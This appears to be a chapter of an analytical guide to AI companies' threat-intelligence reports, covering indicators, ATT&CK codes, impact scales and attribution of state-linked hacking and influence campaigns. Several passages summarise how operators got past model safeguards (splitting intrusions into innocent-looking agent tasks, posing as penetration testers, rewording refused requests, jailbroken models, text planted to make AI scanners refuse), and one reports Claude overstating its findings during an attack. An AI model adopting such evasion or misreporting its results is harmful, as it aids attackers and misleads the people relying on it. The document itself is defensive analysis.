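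Different companies' labels are hard to match. Anthropic described GTG-20006 as a Russian espionage actor and said its attribution was consistent with public reporting that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) lists BlueBravo, APT29 and Cozy Bear as other names for Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft attributed the hotel WiFi attacks to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. A reader who saw GTG-20006 in one report and Storm-2945 in another could easily count the same hackers twice.

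One label can also cover several actors, so counting labels is a poor way to count actors. Anthropic used GTG-34001 for three accounts whose users worked for three different Iranian propaganda institutions. GTG-24015 covers four accounts that supplied various Russian state media outlets, and GTG-50014 covers criminals whom Anthropic suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion collective, though they used separate tools and methods.

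### Indicators of compromise

For a security team, the list of indicators may be the most useful part of a case study. In hacking cases, Anthropic lists indicators such as domains, Telegram groups and the network addresses an attacker used. In influence cases, the indicators are websites and social media accounts.

In GTG-54002, for example, LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites in about 20 languages. Each site had fictional journalists and its own X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the articles. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from genuine reporting, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different countries. Anthropic inferred that the agency worked for whoever was paying. The network's 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo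 typically supported the government's position, but Anthropic could not confirm who the customers were and found no evidence that a government had directed the work.

LKM registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran all the sites from a single deployment on shared hosting, although the sites looked independent. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anthropic released the identifier of the shared deployment and a sample of the domains and X accounts, and offered the full list separately. The identifier is probably more useful than any single domain, because other companies could use it to find sites that Anthropic had missed.

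Indicators go out of date, and AI may shorten their useful life. GTG-20006 used agents to check whether security products recognised its malware and to rewrite it until they no longer did. The group had also automated the registration of new phishing domains. A fingerprint of an old file may be of little help against such an actor, although an organisation can still use it to detect a past break-in.

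### The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue describes attackers' behaviour, which is harder for them to change than the particular files and addresses that indicators identify. It has two main levels. A *tactic* is what the attacker is trying to achieve at some stage, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. Each technique has a code, such as T1566 for phishing, so analysts at different companies can be sure they mean the same thing.

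Some techniques have subdivisions. T1027 covers ways of disguising files, and T1027.016 covers one of them, inserting junk code. In its May 2026 AI Threat Tracker, Google applied T1027.016 to CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families that attackers had used against Ukrainian organisations. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving status in 32 places, though this had nothing to do with its purpose. Google concluded that a language model had probably generated the useless code to make the program look harmless.

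MITRE's companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks that involve AI systems and includes techniques that ATT&CK lacks, such as getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Google's May tracker ends with tables of 13 ATT&CK techniques and 12 ATLAS techniques. Nine of the 13 ATT&CK techniques belong to the stages before a break-in, when attackers study the target and prepare tools. This fits Google's observation that attackers, like other users, mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting.

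ATT&CK codes are good for comparing what attackers did, but not how well they did it or how much AI contributed. T1566, the code for phishing, covers both a clumsy mass email and GTG-20006's phishing platform, which imitated government organisations. ATT&CK is also not much help with influence operations, because it catalogues hacking techniques.

### What the model refused

Many case studies mention requests that the model refused. For example, Claude refused when the operator of GTG-04001 asked it to name real people as militants. Refusals show where the safeguards worked, but it also matters what the user did next.

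In the Malaysian election case, GTG-84005, Claude fully or partly refused several requests and identified one fabricated dossier as material for political defamation. The operators negotiated milder wording and kept building toward the same capability. Their platform eventually managed more than 1,000 fake X accounts and had data for targeting voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. In a case involving Russian state media, Claude flagged some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present the claims as confirmed.

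Partial refusals are harder to judge. One user in the "Tech and Tariffs" cluster asked ChatGPT to propose a system for monitoring "key persons" on social media. OpenAI reported that the model wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing the data, but offered no ideas for collecting it. The advice may have had little value, but it still went to somebody planning surveillance.

The Burke Institute report mentions no refusals, which isn't surprising, because a request for a LinkedIn post about a think tank's article looks innocent without information about who is behind the think tank. Readers can learn little about how reliable a safeguard is from a list of refusals unless they also know how many similar requests the model fulfilled.

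### Uplift

Anthropic also tries to describe *uplift*, which it defines as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". It considers uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth.

Its cases suggest what it means by speed, scale and depth. In a case that shows speed, an intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In one that shows scale, GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, found an attack that worked on one AI company and tried it on about thirty others in roughly four days. Depth seems to mean how thoroughly an actor can exploit a target or a subject. GTG-20006 stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it with Claude's help. The actor identified the hardware components and suppliers and found details of an unannounced product.

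The three headings don't quite match Anthropic's definition of uplift as additional harm, because speed and scale describe the attacker's activity. For example, GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model. That part of the campaign showed a great deal of speed and scale, but every attempt failed. Anthropic makes a related point about autonomy, noting that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

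To estimate what the work would have taken without AI, Anthropic mostly relies on its investigators' judgement that similar work would once have required a team. That judgement is plausible for many of these cases, but whether anyone can measure uplift from such records is a separate question.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in 2020. "Breakout" means that material spreads beyond the operation's own accounts and their immediate community. The scale is based on where the material spread because investigators can usually see that, but can rarely tell whether it changed anyone's mind.

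| Category | How far the operation spread | Example, with the company that scored it |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs" (OpenAI) |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | GTG-54002 (Anthropic) |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute, lower end (OpenAI) |
| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream media | GTG-04001 (Anthropic) |
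| Five | Amplification by prominent people, such as celebrities or politicians | "Dark Clark" (OpenAI) |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | – |

Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks score above Category One or Two. Lautman (2026) reported in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation* that "Dark Clark", a Russian campaign in Latin America, was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had reported disrupting.

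Johnson justified the score by citing the fact-checks and official denials that the campaign provoked. These show that a false story had become prominent, but they are not amplification by a prominent person. Lautman mentioned that a member of the European Parliament responded to one of the planted stories, which is closer to the definition.

A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. OpenAI assigned Category Four to an Iranian campaign that placed nearly 100 articles under false names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Johnson noted that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Anthropic gave the radio operation GTG-04001 the same score. Both got into the media, which is what Category Four requires, but they may have reached very different numbers of people.

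The boundary between Categories Two and Three is also less firm than the table suggests. Anthropic put the Malaysian operation in Category Two because it had spread across several platforms without evidence of reaching authentic communities. It put the Bangladeshi operator with 29 Claude accounts in Category Three, although it found no evidence that the videos had reached an audience beyond the channels that carried them on three platforms. That sounds like Category Two under the 2020 definitions. Anthropic may have believed that some of the channels belonged to independent people, but it did not give this as a reason.

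The company that publishes a case also assigns its score, and the scale's inventor later joined OpenAI's investigations team. Readers should therefore look at the evidence behind a score, although these ties don't make the scores wrong and expertise is useful in assigning them. Outsiders can check much of that evidence when a company publishes the accounts and websites involved.

They should be equally careful about the explanation for a low score. Anthropic wrote that it had disrupted GTG-54002 early, before the network could build a genuine audience. But the network's commenting accounts dated mostly from June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the operators probably had at least four months. They published at least 8,913 articles. The Category Two score could reflect early disruption, or the network may have failed to interest anyone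 despite having that much time and material.

### How the three companies' formats differ

The table below compares one recent report from each company: OpenAI's on the Burke Institute, Anthropic's from September 2026 and Google's AI Threat Tracker from May 2026.

| Component | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | No list, but the website and some Telegram channels are identifiable | Lists of domains, network addresses and accounts for many cases | No list of addresses or file fingerprints, but names of malware and tools |
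| Quoted prompts | None, only paraphrases | Short phrases from users' sessions and files | One user's prompt, and the prompt built into a piece of malware |
| Names of organisations | The institute, but no sponsor | Many of the operators, but few victims of hacking | Tracked groups and compromised software projects, but few other victims |
| Impact measure | Breakout Scale, views and subscribers | Breakout Scale for influence operations; victims and stolen data for hacking | No common measure |
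| Totals | No number of accounts | Figures within cases, but no overall total | No number of accounts |
| Countermeasures | Account bans | Account bans, new detections and sharing with partners | Disabled accounts, stronger safeguards and a warning to a software maker about a flaw |

This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because technical indicators matter less in a short report about propaganda than in a long one about hacking. But Martin found the same difference between Anthropic's report, which supplied indicators, and an OpenAI collection, which did not. Martin also noted that Anthropic left out broader figures on how much misuse it detects, and neither of the other two reports includes such figures.

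Anthropic's influence cases mostly follow a template, with key findings, a description of how the actor used Claude, and a section on disruption. Google's tracker, unlike the others, groups its findings by what attackers do, such as finding software flaws or disguising malware, so an actor may get only a sentence or two. The tracker says that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test attack code, but not when it did so or whether it used the results against anyone. The tracker also covers AI models other than Google's own. In one of its main cases, criminals had apparently used AI to find and exploit an unknown flaw in an administration tool, and Google did not believe that the model was Gemini.

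Quoted prompts are rare in all three reports, although they let readers judge a request directly. In the user prompt that Google printed, the user tells Gemini to act as a network security expert and says they are auditing a router's files for flaws that would let someone take it over without logging in. Google presented the prompt as an example of the false stories that attackers tell to get past safeguards, but a legitimate security researcher could send the same words. The prompt is suspicious because of who sent it. Google's tracker names a group, UNC2814, that prompted Gemini in this way, but does not explain how Google's analysts recognised the group.

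## How companies say who was behind a campaign

Attribution, or judging who is behind a campaign, often combines four claims that need different evidence: where the operators were, which person or organisation they belonged to, whether a state directed them, and who paid. A company may be sure of one and know nothing about another. In the LKM Company case, for instance, Anthropic identified the agency that ran the fake news sites but not its customers.

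### Where the operators were

Location is usually the easiest claim for a model provider to support. The provider has users' network addresses, phone numbers and billing details, and knows their working hours and the language of their prompts. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed a campaign aimed at several African countries. Most of the prompts were in English, but according to INPACT, the group behind All Eyes on Wagner, some contained detailed instructions or comments in Russian that seemed to come from a superior.

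All of these signs can mislead. Anthropic found influence operators who disguised their location with VPNs, foreign phone numbers and third-party services. Working hours suggest a time zone, which many countries may share. Moscow, for example, is in the same time zone as Istanbul, Riyadh and Nairobi. Working hours are also weaker evidence when AI agents do the work. GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, had thirteen agents that collected documents on a schedule, whether or not anyone was at a keyboard.

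Language alone is also weak evidence of who ran a campaign. Millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, and the Russian speaker behind GTG-04001 worked in Bangui. Persian-speaking propagandists may work for the Iranian government or, like the MEK, against it. Investigators therefore look for several signs that agree. An operator can easily fake any one of them, but it would be tedious to write thousands of prompts in a foreign language, during another country's office hours, without making a mistake.

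### Which person or organisation they belonged to

Companies are often less certain about who ran a campaign than about where it came from. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), a report on a campaign aimed at Africa and the UK, OpenAI said outright that the activity "originated in Russia", but only that it "appeared consistent with" an operation run by a marketing company.

Providers can sometimes trace a campaign to individuals. Anthropic concluded that the GTG-10007 hackers probably lived in Changsha, in China's Hunan province, and identified two of them as computing undergraduates at a university in the province. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic did not explain how it knew this. People give AI models their CVs and ask for help with interviews, so the users may have supplied the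 information themselves.

Billing names are easier to fake. In the GTG-04001 case, INPACT found that media linked to Politology had been running a smear campaign against the former French embassy employee named on one of the invoices. An investigator who trusted the invoice would have blamed one of the network's own targets. Stolen API keys, like those the hacktivist GTG-50029 used, can also lead investigators to an innocent party.

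The provider has an advantage when operators invent identities for the public, because it can see what they ask the model to write. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including workers, students and mothers. They had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, encouraging him to talk about failures of American policy. The YouTuber would have seen only a message from a sympathetic immigrant.

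Shared content can suggest that two campaigns belong to the same organisation, but it is weak evidence. An X account in the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign posted the same images of the Philippine president as accounts in "Nine-emdash Line", an earlier Chinese operation. OpenAI called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", which seems right, since anyone can repost an image.

### Whether a state directed them

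The best evidence of state direction would be an order from an official. A model provider will rarely have one, so investigators usually have to infer state direction from the choice of targets and tasks.

GTG-10007 shows how ambiguous the evidence of who was behind a campaign can be. The group's agents gathered military doctrine, official publications and regional defence reporting, which Anthropic thought matched the priorities of state intelligence. The group also surveyed the networks of foreign governments. But at least two members were students, and Anthropic found that the group's hands-on hacking was directed only at victims in China. Anthropic also found that the group took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, which is hard to reconcile with the previous finding unless the automated workflows did that part. The hackers could have been contractors, or students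 gathering material to sell or to show an employer. Anthropic called the case espionage, but did not say that the Chinese state had ordered it.

Investigators used to treat technical sophistication as a sign of state backing, because few groups without a government's money could afford the staff. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". The attacker labelled GTG-50029, for example, was one person who broke into at least 14 organisations and built a search engine for the stolen personal data. Investigators now have to rely more on who was targeted, although criminals and spies both steal from governments and companies.

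The terms companies use can make a claim sound stronger than it is. "State-aligned" may mean only that the propaganda suits a government, whereas "state-directed" means that someone in the government gives instructions. Anthropic used both terms for GTG-04001, a few paragraphs apart.

### Who paid

A provider can see who pays for a subscription, but the payer may be a reseller or an employee using a false name. A €20 monthly payment also doesn't reveal who finances a radio station. The evidence that Russia's SVR financed Politology came from documents that journalists obtained.

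Layan and colleagues read a paper prepared for a 15 December 2023 meeting between the SVR and Politology's head. In it, someone affiliated with the SVR asked how Politology would spend bank transfers so that they looked normal to Russian regulators. Five days later, Intertechtrade LLC and JSC Inter signed a contract. The journalists concluded that the SVR would send money to Intertechtrade, which would pass it to JSC Inter in cash deposits and transfers small enough to avoid attention. Intertechtrade's registered director was probably fictitious.

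Part of this is inference, since the contract was between two companies and neither was openly the SVR. It is still far better evidence about money than a model provider would normally have, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have known about the arrangement only if a user had mentioned it in a chat.

### What the confidence words mean

Intelligence agencies rate the probability of a judgement separately from the quality of the evidence for it. Under American intelligence standards, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. "High confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning. AI developers have adopted these terms but mostly don't give the percentages.

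| Wording | Case | What the company is claiming |
|---|---|---|
| "originated in Russia" | "Stop News" (OpenAI) | A definite location |
| "very likely" | Burke Institute's promoters in Russia (OpenAI) | A location with a small chance of error |
| "appeared consistent with" | A marketing company behind "Stop News" (OpenAI) | The evidence fits this explanation, but may fit others |
| "high confidence" | Chinese state sponsorship of GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | The evidence is strong, in the company's own view |
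| "suspected" | ShinyHunters affiliates (Anthropic) | A working conclusion that could change |
| "insufficient to conclusively establish" | "Tech and Tariffs" and "Nine-emdash Line" (OpenAI) | A possible link that the company has not accepted |

A company can hedge an attribution in one part of a report and leave the hedge out in another. In June 2026 OpenAI judged that two account clusters had probably come from China, but when it explained why the case mattered, it wrote of "PRC-origin influence operators" without the "probably". The most cautious wording is usually the best to rely on, and it tends to be in the part about the actor.

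### GTG-1002: what Anthropic reported

The attribution of GTG-1002 is the most disputed in these reports. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, summarized a 13-page report with the same title.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity involving Claude Code. Over the next ten days it mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and some of the organisations affected. It found that the attackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

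The attackers built a framework around Claude Code and the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. A person chose each target, and the framework split the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password. It gave these to separate Claude agents so that each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs.

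In the successful attacks, Claude mapped the victim's network, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one example from Anthropic's full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes.

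Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with perhaps four to six critical decision points for people in each hacking campaign. It did not explain how it had calculated the percentage. In the full report, the figure is the share of "tactical" work, but in the summary it is the share of the whole campaign, which would also include choosing the targets and building the framework. The figure is very unlikely to measure time spent on the attack, because the two examples would typically put the human share of that time at around 5 per cent.

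Speed was part of the evidence for autonomy. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, often several per second. No person could have typed them that fast, but a conventional script could have sent them, so speed alone doesn't show that a model was deciding what to do. Anthropic could also read what Claude had done between human approvals, which is better evidence, but outsiders couldn't see it.

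The summary originally gave the request rate as "thousands of requests per second". Anthropic corrected this on 14 November, a day after publication. The error had greatly overstated the rate, but correcting it did not change the account of what Claude had done.

Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings during the attack. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

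The attribution was much less detailed. Anthropic called GTG-1002 "a Chinese state-sponsored group" without qualification in the full report, and made the same judgement "with high confidence" in the summary. It didn't describe any network address, language, working pattern or resemblance to a known group that pointed to China in either document. The targets would certainly interest an intelligence service, and the attackers seem to have handed their access to other teams for longer operations, which suggests a sizeable organisation. Neither fact identifies a country, and the handover could also fit a criminal group, since criminals sell access to one another.

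### The criticism, and what came later

Security researchers objected almost immediately. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticised the lack of any indicators of compromise and argued that defenders' existing detections would probably work against open-source tools. The pseudonymous blogger djnn also criticised the missing indicators and said Anthropic had accused a state without showing its grounds. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much out of models that often refused or failed everyone else. Some critics also suspected a commercial motive.

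The strongest complaint is that Anthropic published no indicators, the technical traces that an attack leaves. It named no victims either, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's word that the attacks had happened and that China was responsible. Open-source tools leave fewer distinctive files than custom malware, but the attackers must still have connected from some network address.

Anthropic answers this only in part. It wrote that it had notified authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations "where appropriate". Those recipients may have been able to check the findings, but any results stayed private. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only what happened on Claude. It said it was publishing the case to help others strengthen their defences, and including indicators would have served that purpose well.

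Later evidence has undercut Tentler's doubt that AI could have done most of the work in 2025. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found the same way of working in every class of attacker it had investigated. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, agents did nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours. This evidence also comes from Anthropic, but anyone can download PentAGI, an open framework that automates much of the same process, and see what it does.

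The September report was also easier to check, because it included indicators and Microsoft had already described the hotel WiFi attacks. This makes Anthropic's investigators more credible in general, but the evidence about GTG-1002 is still missing.

The later findings, if anything, make it harder to judge who was behind the 2025 campaign. If lone criminals can now run such campaigns, the scale of GTG-1002's operation is weaker evidence of state backing than it may have seemed at the time. Anthropic had also changed its wording by September, when it called the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", though that may only be house style, since it used "suspected" for state groups elsewhere in the same report. The campaign probably took place much as Anthropic described it, but the claim that the Chinese state was behind it still depends on evidence that Anthropic has not published.

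### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

OpenAI was more careful in its October 2026 report on a Russian and an Iranian influence operation, and did not name the organisation behind either.

The Russian operation is called "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, one of its fake identities. The users wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian, appeared to be in Russia and connected through VPNs. They wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. As Mia Clark, they paid researchers in the region to work for the Social Research Center, which supposedly studied relations between India and Latin America. According to Lautman, OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them original research. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians, so they could have told an investigator only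 about Mia Clark.

In Peru, the operatives posed as education officials and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. They told their superiors that some schools had obeyed and sent photographs, and that Peruvian and Polish media had covered the events. OpenAI confirmed that the articles existed.

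The operatives used ChatGPT extensively to write these reports to their superiors. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), this exposed campaigns that had not previously been linked to Russia. Internal reports are attractive evidence because their writers don't expect the public to read them, but the writers also want to impress their superiors. OpenAI found that in some reports the operatives exaggerated their successes or took credit for things they had not caused. The reports also show that there was a hierarchy, but not whether it led to a company, a politician or an intelligence service.

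The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used seven fake journalists to offer online publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk reported that the articles OpenAI found dated from July 2025 to October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write pitches to editors, draft internal reports, and produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The accounts appeared to originate in Iran and mostly used Persian prompts. OpenAI did not identify the people or organisations responsible, so the published attribution is mainly a claim about location.

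Some press coverage went further than OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) presented both operations as examples of what "state actors" can do with AI. OpenAI had reported only that the evidence suggested connections between "Dark Clark" and Politology, but *OpenAI Uncovered a Russian AI Campaign* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet BlackSeaNews, said that, according to the researchers, Politology had carried out the campaign. The summary of Dubrovsky's Russian-language article *The Kremlin's "Dark Clark"* said Russia's special services had invented the fictitious woman.

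### Do the two reports that mention Politology confirm each other?

Anthropic also connected GTG-04001, the radio operation in the Central African Republic, to Politology. The two companies' reports cover different campaigns on different continents, and both rely partly on outside reporting, so they don't establish that the companies independently caught the same organisation.

The evidence is good in the Central African case. The two companies acted on the same tip from INPACT, so their bans count as one discovery, and Anthropic credited outside reporting with confirming the identities of the people involved. But the conversations with Claude fit older documents that had nothing to do with AI. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon, Layan and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) reported that Politology's budget for May 2024, about two years before the invoices, set aside nearly $100,000, partly to run Radio Lengo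 Songo. Two different kinds of record therefore connect the station to Politology, which is partial corroboration.

The link to "Dark Clark" is weaker. Lautman gives two reasons for it. The operatives claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and a false story that Argentina's president had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both.

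Neither ground is strong. OpenAI knew from its own records that the operatives took credit for other people's work, and Peruchon and colleagues found the same habit in Politology's internal documents, but it is presumably common among people who have to justify a budget. As for the questions, employees might well ask a chatbot what the press was writing about their employer, but so might rivals or freelancers, especially after newspapers exposed Politology in February 2026.

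By July OpenAI had suspended the ChatGPT accounts linked to Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic, so it could presumably compare them with the "Dark Clark" accounts. If the two sets had shared addresses or payment details, OpenAI would probably have been more definite about a connection. Its caution is only weak evidence against a common operator, because one organisation can have separate teams. INPACT's *Breached* (2026), based on a new leak, reports that Politology planned in spring 2026 to isolate its Central African project from its other "special projects".

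Neither company has published its own evidence that the SVR controls Politology. Anthropic wrote that the organisation was "assessed to have come under the control of" the SVR in late 2023, but did not state who made the assessment. The date matches the journalists' account. iStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) and Peruchon and colleagues both attribute it to European intelligence sources. The journalists all belonged to one consortium and worked mainly from the same leak. They checked the documents against open sources and earlier investigations and consulted European security officials, so there is good reason to take the leak seriously. But an article in the consortium's series and a sentence in Anthropic's report should not count as two separate findings.

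INPACT has described Politology's relationship with the SVR in different ways. *A new chef in the kitchen* (2026) calls Politology "directly controlled" by the SVR, while *Anatomy of deception* (2026), published six days later, says it works "in concert with" the service. Anthropic's description of GTG-04001 as "state-directed" depends on the claim of direct control.

### What would count as confirmation

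A victim's account would settle whether a break-in happened, and roughly when and how. It would have answered much of the criticism of the GTG-1002 report. Victims usually know much less about who attacked them, and many prefer not to discuss it.

Matching indicators can help identify who was behind a campaign. If a security firm finds the published addresses in its own records and had already linked them to a known group, its attribution is independent of the AI company's. A firm that only copies the AI company's label into its database adds no independent evidence.

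Another developer's records can do the same. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". Anthropic's detailed reporting had allowed OpenAI to make the connection. OpenAI's records predated Anthropic's report, so they were separate evidence that one actor had used both companies' models. They could not by themselves show who employed that actor.

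Prosecutors can obtain bank records, seize devices and question people, so an indictment may cover all four claims. In May 2014, fifteen months after Mandiant's report on APT1, American prosecutors charged five officers of the Chinese army unit that Mandiant had named. But the officers have never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

A conviction is stronger evidence of who was behind a campaign. INPACT reports that in August 2025 Angola arrested two operatives associated with Politology, and that they were found guilty in July 2026. Argentina had publicly accused two of Politology's representatives in June 2025, and the Dominican Republic detained a Russian man over alleged links to it that September. All three cases began before the consortium first published in February 2026, so they appear independent of its reporting.

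The accusations in the three countries may not be independent of the leak. In an internal memo dated 24 March 2026, Politology's security team claimed that the leaked information had first gone to third parties and had led to all of the accusations. The memo was partly guesswork, and its writer may have preferred to blame a leak rather than careless colleagues. If the memo was right, the police and the journalists had started from the same information.

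Politology also treated AI tools as a possible source of leaks. According to the same documents, staff must now remove names and other sensitive details from anything they give a language model, and the organisation has decided to run models on its own hardware. If the staff comply, OpenAI and Anthropic will have much less evidence the next time they try to identify them.

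## What the reports have found about AI misuse

The earliest reports describe hackers and propagandists using AI for research, translation, drafting and fixing code, much as office workers do. By late 2026, Anthropic and Google were describing break-ins in which AI agents did most of the hacking, while OpenAI was still comparing the influence operations it found to those from before AI.

### Known methods, done faster

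The findings from 2024 and early 2025 are mainly of historical interest now, because they describe what people did with much weaker models. Microsoft and OpenAI concluded in February 2024 that state hackers were using AI as a productivity tool. Google reached nearly the same conclusion about Gemini in its first analysis, in January 2025, finding that it saved threat actors time but hadn't given them new capabilities.

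OpenAI still held this view in October 2025, when it wrote that threat actors were adding AI to "old playbooks" to move faster and were not getting new offensive capabilities from its models. For example, a gang that already sent phishing emails could use AI to write better ones in more languages, but it still had to trick people into clicking.

This finding is less reassuring than it sounds. If one person can now carry out in a day an attack that used to take a skilled team a month, many more people can do it, even though none of its steps are new. Much of what the companies reported over the next year involved known attacks that AI had made easier.

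### Malware that asks a model for code

In November 2025, Google reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to work faster and were using "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Malware normally contains the code it needs, so a security company that has seen one copy can often recognise the next. The new programs used a language model to write some of their code while running. Google named two families, PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTFLUX. PROMPTSTEAL is the malware that APT28 used against Ukraine, and it got its commands from Qwen. PROMPTFLUX had Gemini rewrite its code to help it avoid antivirus software, though it seemed unfinished.

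Code that a model writes while the malware is running is harder to recognise, but the attacker then depends on someone else's service. The malware usually has to reach the model over the internet, where a network administrator may notice the traffic, and the company running the model can cut off access. Google called this kind of malware "still nascent". Its February 2026 tracker described a newer family, HONESTCUE, which was also experimental and used Gemini to generate code that would download and run further malware.

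The February tracker also covered Xanthorox, a service sold as an independent AI model for criminals. It actually relied on open-source tools and "jailbroken" commercial models, which had been manipulated into ignoring their safety rules. At that point, Google saw threat actors only beginning to take an interest in building AI agents.

### A zero-day exploit probably built with AI

A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists when attackers begin to use it. Finding one and writing a working exploit has usually required rare expertise. In May 2026, Google wrote that attackers were moving to the "industrial-scale application" of AI. One of its main examples was the criminals' exploit, apparently built with AI, that got past an administration tool's two-factor login, the extra check that follows a password. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven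 Cyber Operations Are Scaling* also highlighted Google's finding that groups linked to China and North Korea had significant interest in using AI to discover flaws.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) later treated the May incident as confirmed, and as the first time criminals had produced a zero-day exploit that worked with the help of AI. Google's own claim was weaker. Google didn't believe the model was Gemini, so it presumably had no record of the prompts and had to infer AI's role from other evidence, such as the exploit itself.

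Anthropic's September 2026 report had better evidence, because the company could see the attackers' work. The hacktivist GTG-50029 used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the exploit worked on at least four victims' sites. The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 ran agents around the clock to search the software of network appliances for flaws. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic did not say how many were real, but the group did obtain working exploits for several families of appliances. The claim that attackers can build zero-day exploits with AI is therefore well supported, even if Google's original example depends on inference.

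### Agents in live intrusions

Google's September 2026 tracker covered activity from the second quarter. Gizmodo quoted its conclusion that threat actors had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions", and the main example was a theft of passwords and access keys.

An attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions to set up a group of agents there. The agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses and collected credentials. They fixed errors and changed network addresses without waiting for a person. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker took less than six hours to plan, build and carry out the campaign, which compromised thousands of credentials. The traffic came from the first organisation's addresses, so it looked legitimate.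 CyberInsider reported Google's view that the hacking techniques were not new, and that the campaign mattered because of its speed and the agents' independence.

CyberInsider also reported that Google found an agent-based system called "Recon" on an exposed server. The system later became a working dashboard that could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services.

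AI systems had also become targets. SiliconANGLE reported that a criminal group, UNC6780, had planted malicious code in projects that AI coding assistants copy. Some malware contained text about biological and nuclear weapons, which Google thought was probably meant to make AI-based security scanners refuse to examine the file. Another group, UNC6508, allegedly linked to China, appeared to have run open-weight models on cloud computers it had broken into, where no commercial AI company could monitor its prompts.

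John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said it was now reasonable to assume that every threat actor used AI in some way. Defenders would be wise to plan for this, but it is a working assumption, and Google has not published a count that would confirm it.

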